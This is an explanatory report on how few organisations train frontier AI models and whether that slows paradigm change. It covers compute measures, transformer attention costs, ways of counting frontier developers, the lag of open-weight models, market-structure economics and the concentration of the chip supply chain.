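# Concentration among frontier AI developers and the pace of paradigm change

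## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules that someone wrote by hand. Only a few organisations train the most capable of these networks, the frontier models. Most of those organisations also build on one design, the transformer, and improve it in much the same way, with more chips, more data and a steady flow of refinements. One argument about the future of AI connects these two facts:

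1. Few organisations can train frontier models.
2. Those organisations have invested heavily in one method.
3. They therefore explore alternatives too little and adopt them late.
4. So the field changes method later than it otherwise would.

The second link could produce the third without the first. A hundred developers who had all sunk their money into transformers might be as reluctant to abandon them as five would be. The argument also depends on terms that people use loosely. "Frontier model" can mean a model at or near the highest capability of its time, or one trained with at or near the most computation. The two usually overlap, but an efficient developer can come close to the highest capability with a much smaller training run, so any count of frontier developers depends on the measure. "Method" is even looser, since it can refer to anything from one component to machine learning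 as a whole.

### Training runs and computing power

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Training sets the strength of each connection between units, a number called a weight or parameter. The network produces an output, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, describes two stages of training. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a general base model. Post-training refines this model, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

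Researchers compare runs by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gives a rule of thumb for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes over the data

Tokens are the words or pieces of words into which software splits a text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two when the network processes the token and four when the algorithm works backwards to find how each parameter should change. A network with 100 billion parameters trained once on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. When developers don't disclose these details, Epoch AI estimates the total by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak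 actually reached, which is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs.

These estimates of training compute are rough. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, gives 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for its larger model, while Epoch AI counted the model's operations and got less than a third of that. The discrepancy is tiny compared with the growth since then. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 20 million times the 2017 paper's figure.

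FLOP measure the amount of computation done. The usual unit for computing capacity is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by peak speed, as the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divided by the H100's figure and multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s make 2.3 million H100e. Peak speed is only a specification, and memory and the links between chips also limit real performance. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index that takes these limits into account for inference, the running of finished models. Owning chips is also different from using them, since most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on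 AI Chip Owners* (2026). Most AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle).

The training run that produces a released model is only the last step of the research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that this step took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. So the leaders do explore on a large scale. But the figures do not separate experiments on new architectures from experiments that refine the old one, and the argument depends on that distinction.

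### The transformer and the cost of attention

An architecture is the structure of a neural network, which fixes what operations it performs on its input. In a transformer the central operation is attention, which compares tokens with one another. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It matches the token's query against the keys of the other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

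Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights.

The computation in attention grows with the square of the text's length because QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and one of 2,000 has four million. In recurrent networks, the older design, computation grows only in proportion to length. But they have to process tokens one after another, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains, while a transformer can process a whole training text at once.

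When a text doubles in length, the pairwise part of the work quadruples, while the rest, which handles each token separately, only doubles. The pairwise share therefore grows with the length of the text. With the dimensions of the 2017 model, Epoch AI's formula puts it at about 3 per cent of the work in an attention layer for sentences of 20 tokens and 97 per cent for texts of 20,000 tokens. Pairwise work is thus a small part of the total when a model translates single sentences, but the largest part when it reads a book or a large body of code.

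Clever programming will probably not stop attention's running time from growing with the square of the input length. Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that this growth is unavoidable, even for approximate answers, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Developers who want a faster layer therefore have to change what it computes. Linear attention and state-space layers compress everything the model has read into a summary of fixed size. Their running time grows only in proportion to input length, but the model can no longer look up an individual earlier token. A hybrid model replaces most full-attention layers with these faster ones and keeps some full attention. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, both use three linear layers for every full one, according to *Empowering Hybrid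 Attention Models on NPUs* (2026).

### Four sizes of change

The smallest change is to a component. A developer keeps the transformer but alters its attention, for instance by having each token attend to only some of the earlier tokens (sparse attention) or by storing keys and values in compressed form.

Training methods can change while the architecture stays the same. Reasoning models are the main recent example, and a search limited to successors to the transformer would have missed them. Developers trained existing language models further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, so that the models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of the capability gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation at the time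 of use.

People who ask what comes after the transformer usually mean a change of architecture family, for example to a frontier model built entirely on state-space layers, with no attention.

The largest change would be to abandon large-scale learning. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the current paradigm by scale, by learning and search, and by algorithms that make better use of both. It gives two examples of what would fall outside that paradigm: systems that hardly learn, like the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s, and the emulation of human brains. By that definition, even a complete switch to state-space models would stay within the paradigm. Predictions that "the paradigm" will last and that the transformer will be replaced could therefore both be right.

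Hybrid models fall between a new component and a new family, and how they are classified largely determines whether the field appears to change quickly or slowly. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) sorted 58 published model designs. They found no hybrids among 6 from 2022–23, 9 among 25 from 2024–25, and 17 among 27 from the first nine months of 2026. Their label is broad and includes models that only mix full attention with attention to nearby tokens, and their sample is hand-picked and limited to designs that developers have disclosed. They also compared eleven of the strongest models with downloadable weights and found that all of them keep some means of looking up individual earlier tokens. That makes hybrids look more like a major revision of the transformer than a replacement for it. If they are counted as a new family, however,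 a good part of the field has already switched.

### Invention, proof at scale, adoption

A new method passes through three stages, and concentration need not affect them all in the same direction.

Invention can be cheap. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips. At the invention stage, the number of people free to try odd ideas probably matters more than anyone's budget, so a field with many independent groups should have an advantage.

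Proof at scale means showing that the method still beats the established one with roughly the compute of a frontier model. Many ideas do well in small experiments but lose their lead in large ones. A concentrated field may be faster at this step, because a rich laboratory can pay for a test that nobody else could afford.

Adoption comes when the leading developers build their main models on the method. When there are few leaders, a handful of decisions can move most of the field or hold it back. Adoption can come well after the other stages. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), a review of the alternatives to full attention, reported in October 2025 that none of the top ten models on a popular public ranking was known to be a hybrid or to avoid compute that grows quadratically with input length, although hybrids had been available since 2024. Some of those models may have done so, since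 several leading developers do not publish their architectures.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations hold most of a resource, an output or a market. The common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all N holders:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market split 50, 30 and 20 per cent among three firms scores 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A market split equally among three firms scores about 3,333, which is lower because squaring gives more weight to larger shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies markets scoring 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated and those scoring above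 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Measured concentration depends on which companies are counted and what their shares are based on. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, gives concentration scores of about 490 for developers by number of frontier models released, 1,150 for developers by usage on one platform, and 1,410 for cloud providers.

Applying the formula to methods as well as firms shows why concentration and lock-in are separate. Suppose a hundred equal developers all train transformers. The index for firms is 100, about as low as any real market gets, while the index for methods is 10,000. If a single company instead divides its research equally among four architectures, the index for firms is 10,000 and the index for methods is 2,500. Lock-in, the persistence of a method because leaving it is costly, can occur in the first case as well as in a market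 with a few large firms, because the process that produces it doesn't require there to be few developers. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how lock-in can build up. An architecture that runs well on the available chips attracts better tools and more investment, which make it more attractive still.

### The counterfactual question

The fourth link of the argument is that the field changes method "later than it otherwise would". A fair test would consider whether the field would have changed method sooner if the world's chips, money and researchers for frontier AI had been spread over more organisations, with the totals unchanged. The totals need to stay the same because comparing today's industry with one that had both more organisations and more money would also test the effect of the extra money.

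Suppose a million H100 chips, working at 35 per cent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, were divided equally among developers. Five organisations with 200,000 chips each could each finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about twelve weeks, while fifty with 20,000 each would need more than two years. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. None of the fifty could therefore sensibly do the run without pooling chips. But fifty organisations, rather than five, would be deciding separately what to try, each at a tenth of the scale. Whether that brings a paradigm change forward depends on which stage was holding it up.

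If the transformer persists, the cause could be concentration, lock-in that would bind any number of firms, or both, with each making the other worse. It may also be that no alternative is good enough yet, in which case the field is not late in replacing it. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* gives some support to this last explanation. It finds that full attention avoids many limitations of designs that need less compute, though it also cites the difficulty of leaving a mature set of tools.

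Smaller developers can help tell these explanations apart, because they buy the same chips as the leaders and use much of the same software. If they keep to the transformer just as firmly, the small number of leaders explains little. If they switch first, concentration becomes a more likely explanation, but that would not prove it. The same review found the alternatives gaining ground mainly in models for phones and other small devices, where memory and computing power are scarce. A small developer may switch early simply because it has a greater need to save both.

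## How many organisations train frontier models, and why so few

Comparing the leaders with smaller developers requires a definition of who the leaders are. Reasonable definitions give anything from two organisations to twenty or more. The lists also differ in membership, especially in which Chinese developers they include.

### Counting by training compute

The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. In mid-2025, Epoch AI found 33 models above that threshold, from twelve developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and Z.ai had two each, and Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco had one each. Alibaba would be the thirteenth developer if Epoch AI's later, speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen3-Max is correct.

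Epoch AI estimates that only three models, from two developers, exceed 10^26 FLOP, ten times that threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The estimates for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 are speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) had projected about 10 such models by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios running from 10 to 80.

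The public data is too incomplete to show whether the projection of ten models was wrong, even though only three are known. Developers have stopped publishing the details outsiders use to estimate compute, and Epoch AI gives no figure for most leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The true number is probably well above three, but it may still be lower than a simple extrapolation would suggest, since Epoch AI's (again speculative) estimate for GPT-5 is only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

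Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated as frontier models use more compute. In 2023, when GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a model above 10^25 was at the frontier. The 10^25 threshold is now a fiftieth of what xAI used for Grok 4. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. That growth could occur with any degree of concentration at the frontier.

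A relative threshold avoids the problem. Epoch AI also counted the notable models each year that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The historical median is three. The number has grown by about 11 per cent a year since 2010, though the trend is weak, while the total number of notable models grew almost twice as fast. If Grok 4 is taken as the largest run, the threshold is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have trained models above it. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, is right at the threshold, and Google has almost certainly trained something larger since. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was just above it, but Meta was still training the model at the time. That gives three to five organisations.

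### Counting by capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into a single number. Its scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 led on 1 September 2026 with 162.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point behind.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model within five points of the top score. Moonshot's Kimi K3 missed that cutoff by less than two-tenths of a point and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash by less than four-tenths. Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta were all within eight points, while Z.ai, in ninth place, was more than ten points behind the top score. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is roughly four months of progress and eight points is roughly seven. The scores are uncertain by a few points,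 and the 90 per cent intervals for Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 overlap slightly.

A stricter measure counts only developers that have ranked first. Between March 2023 and September 2026, 18 models topped the index on release, and all came from three companies: 13 from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. The lead changes quickly among them. GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year, but Epoch AI found that no later model up to mid-2026 had led for much more than three months.

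### Counting releases

The broadest count includes every developer of a notable model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list that Epoch AI's staff compile by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or mattered historically. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 per cent. Universities made one alone and five with companies. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7.

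The report's chart lists 20 organisations with a total of 90 models. OpenAI's 21.1 per cent share contributes 446 to the HHI. Google adds 178, Alibaba 149, Anthropic 60 and the other sixteen about 162. The total is about 995, just under the level at which the U.S. Department of Justice considers a market moderately concentrated.

That figure is low for an industry often described as an oligopoly because it is based on release counts, which count each model once, whatever it cost and however many people use it. The University of Illinois has three models on the chart, the same as Meta. LG AI Research has four, one fewer than xAI, which ran the largest known training run. Applying the same formula to the 18 models that topped the ECI gives about 5,600. Neither number is a market share, but the second is closer to what people mean when they say a few companies lead the field.

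| Definition | Developers | Chinese developers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the top of the ECI, September 2026 | 2 | none |
| Estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP | 2 known | none |
| Topped the ECI at any time since March 2023 | 3 | none |
| Within 8 points of the top of the ECI, September 2026 | 8 | Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| Estimated training compute above 10^25 FLOP | 13 | Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai |
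| At least one notable model in 2025 | 20 or more | Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Baidu, Ant Group and several universities |

Alibaba is the only Chinese developer that passes both the 10^25 and the eight-point tests. DeepSeek gets close to the top with comparatively little computation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used even less, though Kimi K3 is a much larger model and may well have passed 10^25. Z.ai passed 10^25 FLOP in early 2024 with GLM-4, then used less than half as much computation to train GLM-4.7, a far better model released in late 2025.

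The choice of margin affects the argument about slow leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a hybrid model, so if an eight-point margin defines the frontier, Moonshot is included and frontier developers have begun to adopt hybrids. A five-point margin excludes Moonshot by less than the error in its score, and the two remaining companies don't publish their architectures.

### How far behind the open models are

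Most of the followers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while the leaders keep theirs private and sell access. The lag between the best open-weight model and the best closed model therefore roughly measures how long a lead at the frontier lasts.

In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models. The research engineer Sebastian Raschka compared models on one fixed version of an index of test scores. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reported that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

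The gap did not narrow steadily in Raschka's release-day figures for older models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

Other estimates of the lag are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or eight ECI points, for the first part of 2026. At 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months. The two figures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cybersecurity lag in October 2026 at six to seven months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for the leading Chinese open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

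The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Three months is therefore probably an underestimate for practical work.

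### Why a growing market has not brought in more leaders

The most obvious barrier is cost. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of hardware for the largest training run had roughly tripled each year. If that continued, the leading cluster would cost about $200 billion in 2030. In Epoch's conservative scenario, where investment stalls after the clusters then under construction, it would cost $30 billion.

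Company spending has risen just as steeply. *Leading AI companies*, by Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. That total does not separate research from serving customers. A single training run can cost far less. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. But a newcomer who could afford only the final run would still lack the cluster, the staff and the many earlier experiments it depends on.

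Once a model exists, copying it costs almost nothing. If development costs F and each use costs c, the average cost of q uses is

average cost = F/q + c

and the developer with the most customers has the lowest costs. The effect is weaker than with ordinary software, because c is not close to zero. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up for serving the model uses at least 64 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.

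Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra based their analysis of the industry, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), on this cost structure. They found fierce competition among the leading developers, but also economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. The economies of scope arise because one general model can serve programmers, lawyers and students, which lets its developer spread the cost over many markets. Their two main worries were that the market might tip towards a single winner and that companies might use control of one stage of production, such as cloud computing, to gain an advantage at another. The record since then on the first worry is mixed, because no single developer has pulled away but the same three companies have taken turns in the lead.

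High fixed costs do not by themselves explain why the group stays so small while the market grows. Suppose customers spend a total of S, N equal firms compete for it, and each must pay a fixed cost F to take part. In Cournot's model, the textbook account of competition among a few firms, each firm earns S/N² before it pays F. New firms enter until those earnings just cover the cost, which gives

N = √(S/F)

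A market four times as large can then support twice as many firms. AI revenue has multiplied in a few years, so by this reasoning many more firms should be training frontier models by now.

The economist John Sutton explained why it might not in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. In the model above, firms take the cost of entry as given. Sutton considered markets where firms choose how much to sink into research or advertising to make buyers prefer their product, and he called these costs endogenous. In a larger market a better product brings in more money, so each firm spends more, and the cost of keeping up rises with the size of the market.

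A simple version shows how completely this can cancel the effect of growth. Suppose buyers choose whichever product offers the most quality for its price, and raising quality by 1 per cent raises a firm's fixed cost by γ per cent. Each firm spends until a further improvement would cost as much as it brings in:

γF = 2S(N − 1)²/N³

Entry still continues until F = S/N². Putting the second equation into the first gives

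N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2

In this model, the number of firms does not depend on the size of the market, only on γ, which measures how quickly quality becomes expensive. If γ is 4, there is room for between three and four firms, whether customers spend $10 billion or $1 trillion, and each firm's sunk cost is about 7 per cent of customers' total spending. If γ is 10, there is room for nearly seven firms.

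The frontier fits this pattern fairly well. Investment in the largest training run tripled each year, revenue grew at a similar pace, and the number of models near that scale barely changed. Buyers also seem to pay much more for slightly better models. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI, though several of them are only months behind. Export controls complicate the comparison because they would limit the number of leading Chinese developers whatever the economics. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company was short of advanced chips, not money, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*.

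Sutton's mechanism does not depend on the transformer. Any method that kept improving with more spending would tend to support only a few leaders. If extra spending soon stopped helping, γ would be higher and there would be room for more leaders. A change of architecture might therefore replace the leaders without increasing their number.

### How others follow cheaply

Followers can come close to the leaders without matching their spending, because the compute needed for a given level of capability falls quickly. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored within half a point of xAI's Grok 4 on the ECI less than five months after Grok 4's release. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used less than a hundredth of the training compute. Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient, since GPT-5 beat it with about an eighth of the compute. But small models also catch up quickly. According to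 Epoch AI, models that can run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier models of a year earlier or less.

Some of this comes from better data and published methods. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several benchmarks after its developers pruned and cleaned their training data. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* describes Chinese developers' wide use of mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each query. But leading developers are publishing less about their methods, and the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 did not release their training code.

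Distillation is the most disputed route. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so benefits from the leader's work for little more than the price of the queries. American companies complain that Chinese developers do this with American models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation contributes. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged that Moonshot had clearly distilled from Claude, but that this was far from a full explanation of Kimi K3's strength. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and he thought its size accounted for much of the gain.

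Models close to the frontier are no longer especially cheap to use. On one set of tasks that Hindustan Times cites, DeepSeek's best model cost an average of $0.04 per task and Claude Fable cost $2.75. Kimi K3, the model closest behind the three leaders, cost $0.95, about a third as much as Fable but about 24 times as much as DeepSeek's model.

Money alone does not guarantee a place near the front. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, yet by Raschka's measure its open-weight model Ergo trailed closed models by 175 days, while Moonshot, a start-up, was much closer. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* describes Ergo as selling for a tenth of the price of the closed models it trails.

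Whether the followers can keep up depends on what they earn. Open-weight models made up eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But a model's maker earns little from usage when any cloud company can sell the same model. Between May and September 2025, closed providers took 96 per cent of model revenue on OpenRouter. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term position of open models as more a question of economics than of ability.

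Distillation can help new architectures spread because it passes on a model's behaviour but not its structure, so a developer can train a network of one design on the outputs of another. Moonshot seems to have done something like this with a hybrid model that learned partly from Claude. A follower can therefore try a different architecture within a few months of the frontier without first paying to rediscover everything the leaders found.

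## Who controls the computing power, from chip factory to laboratory

Training a model of any architecture takes chips, and several industries are involved in getting them to a laboratory and running. Most of these industries have fewer companies than AI development does. Suppliers such as memory makers don't choose what their customers train, so a narrow supply chain does not by itself favour the transformer. It can still affect the pace of change, because it limits the supply of chips and someone has to decide who gets them.

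### Machines, factories and memory

Chip production begins with lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, does about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI. AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American designers, used only about 12 per cent of advanced production in 2025. Much of the rest went into phones, personal computers and network equipment. An AI chip designer that needed more capacity could outbid a phone company instead of waiting for TSMC to build another factory. That will get harder as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process and AI takes a larger share of the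 most advanced capacity.

Packaging and memory have no such reserve, since AI uses almost all of both. An AI processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data sit side by side on a thin, very densely wired layer of silicon. TSMC joins these parts in a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies CoWoS as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of the supply. TSMC then expanded, and the designers' share fell to between 80 and 85 per cent.

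Memory became the next bottleneck. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the HBM, and the four designers used almost all of it in the second half of 2025. By then, American export controls had closed off the Chinese market, to which Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024. New chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the designers' component costs. In May 2026, all three makers were effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reported that the shortage would probably last through 2027.

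### Chip designers

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That was about 65 per cent of the roughly 20 million sold by all designers. Google's TPUs came to about 3.7 million H100e, or 19 per cent. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Each has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, so together they made up about 5 per cent of the total. AMD, Huawei and some older chips account for most of the rest.

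These shares cover everything sold over several years, and Google's share of new chips is probably higher. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, the American company that supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. The whole industry sold about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024, they reached about 8 million in the third quarter of 2026, and TPUs made up about a quarter of that total.

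Outside Google, most developers still seem to train on Nvidia hardware. Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing open-weight models, looked at the documentation of its 4,000 most downloaded models in May 2026. Many of the leading American and Chinese developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips, while few besides Google had used TPUs. Dependence on one kind of chip could hold back new architectures, since chips run some operations much faster than others.

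Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as their main source of it, at least by rated speed. These figures exclude smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Chinese buyers may have smuggled in more Nvidia computing power than the roughly 400,000 H100 equivalents they bought officially. Even at the highest estimate, Chinese companies would own only about 13 per cent of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which is the largest data centre in the world.

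### Owners

Five companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the total. The five companies' exact share is less certain than its rise, because an earlier version of the estimate put it at about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent.

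Nobody publishes a register of chip owners, so Epoch AI starts from each designer's sales and divides them among buyers. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia is harder because it has many customers. The company says that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, and financial analysts estimate how much each of them buys. Epoch AI then checks the results against the companies' total capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The same share in 2025 would have meant that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI, so Epoch AI raised it to about 13 per cent.

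It also corrects for discounts, since hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 per cent less than smaller cloud companies. If they make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, then each dollar they spend buys

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With h at one half, this comes to 3 to 6 per cent more chips. That is a real advantage but a small one, and it would hardly keep a well-funded newcomer out.

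Companies that own AI chips don't necessarily use them for frontier research, or use them at all. Hyperscalers rent chips to other companies, run their own AI laboratories, and put AI into products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI can't tell which of these uses takes the most computing power. Some capacity is rented more than once, as when Microsoft rents from smaller cloud companies and then rents that capacity to its own customers. Meta owns the equivalent of more than 2 million H100 chips and still rents from Google.

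### Users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are each allotted part of a parent company's fleet. A list of owners would therefore leave out two of the leading developers and greatly overstate the resources of two others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each laboratory could actually use in December 2025:

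| Laboratory | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These totals include idle chips as well as those used for research, training and inference. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving customers and R&D in 2025, which implies roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents for R&D.

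OpenAI's figure has the strongest evidence because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. How much computing capacity that power provides depends on the chips. A megawatt runs about 690 H100s or about 480 of Nvidia's newer GB200s. Each GB200 has the computing capacity of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,200 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of new chips matched Nvidia's sales in each year, after a delay for installation. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million it estimated from power.

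The figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a less neutral source, a memo from OpenAI to its own investors. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or its Amazon and Google chips may have been cheaper. A separate count of the chips in Amazon's data centres for Anthropic is at least consistent with a total above a million chips.

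For Google DeepMind, the calculation runs through the parent company. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which roughly 69 per cent was installed and running. Google says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35 per cent of that half and 57 per cent of the other, or 46 per cent overall:

5.0 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

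DeepMind's interval is so wide because of the two guesses. Meta's estimate has the same weakness, because Meta doesn't disclose how it divides chips between its laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres.

### How concentrated each link is

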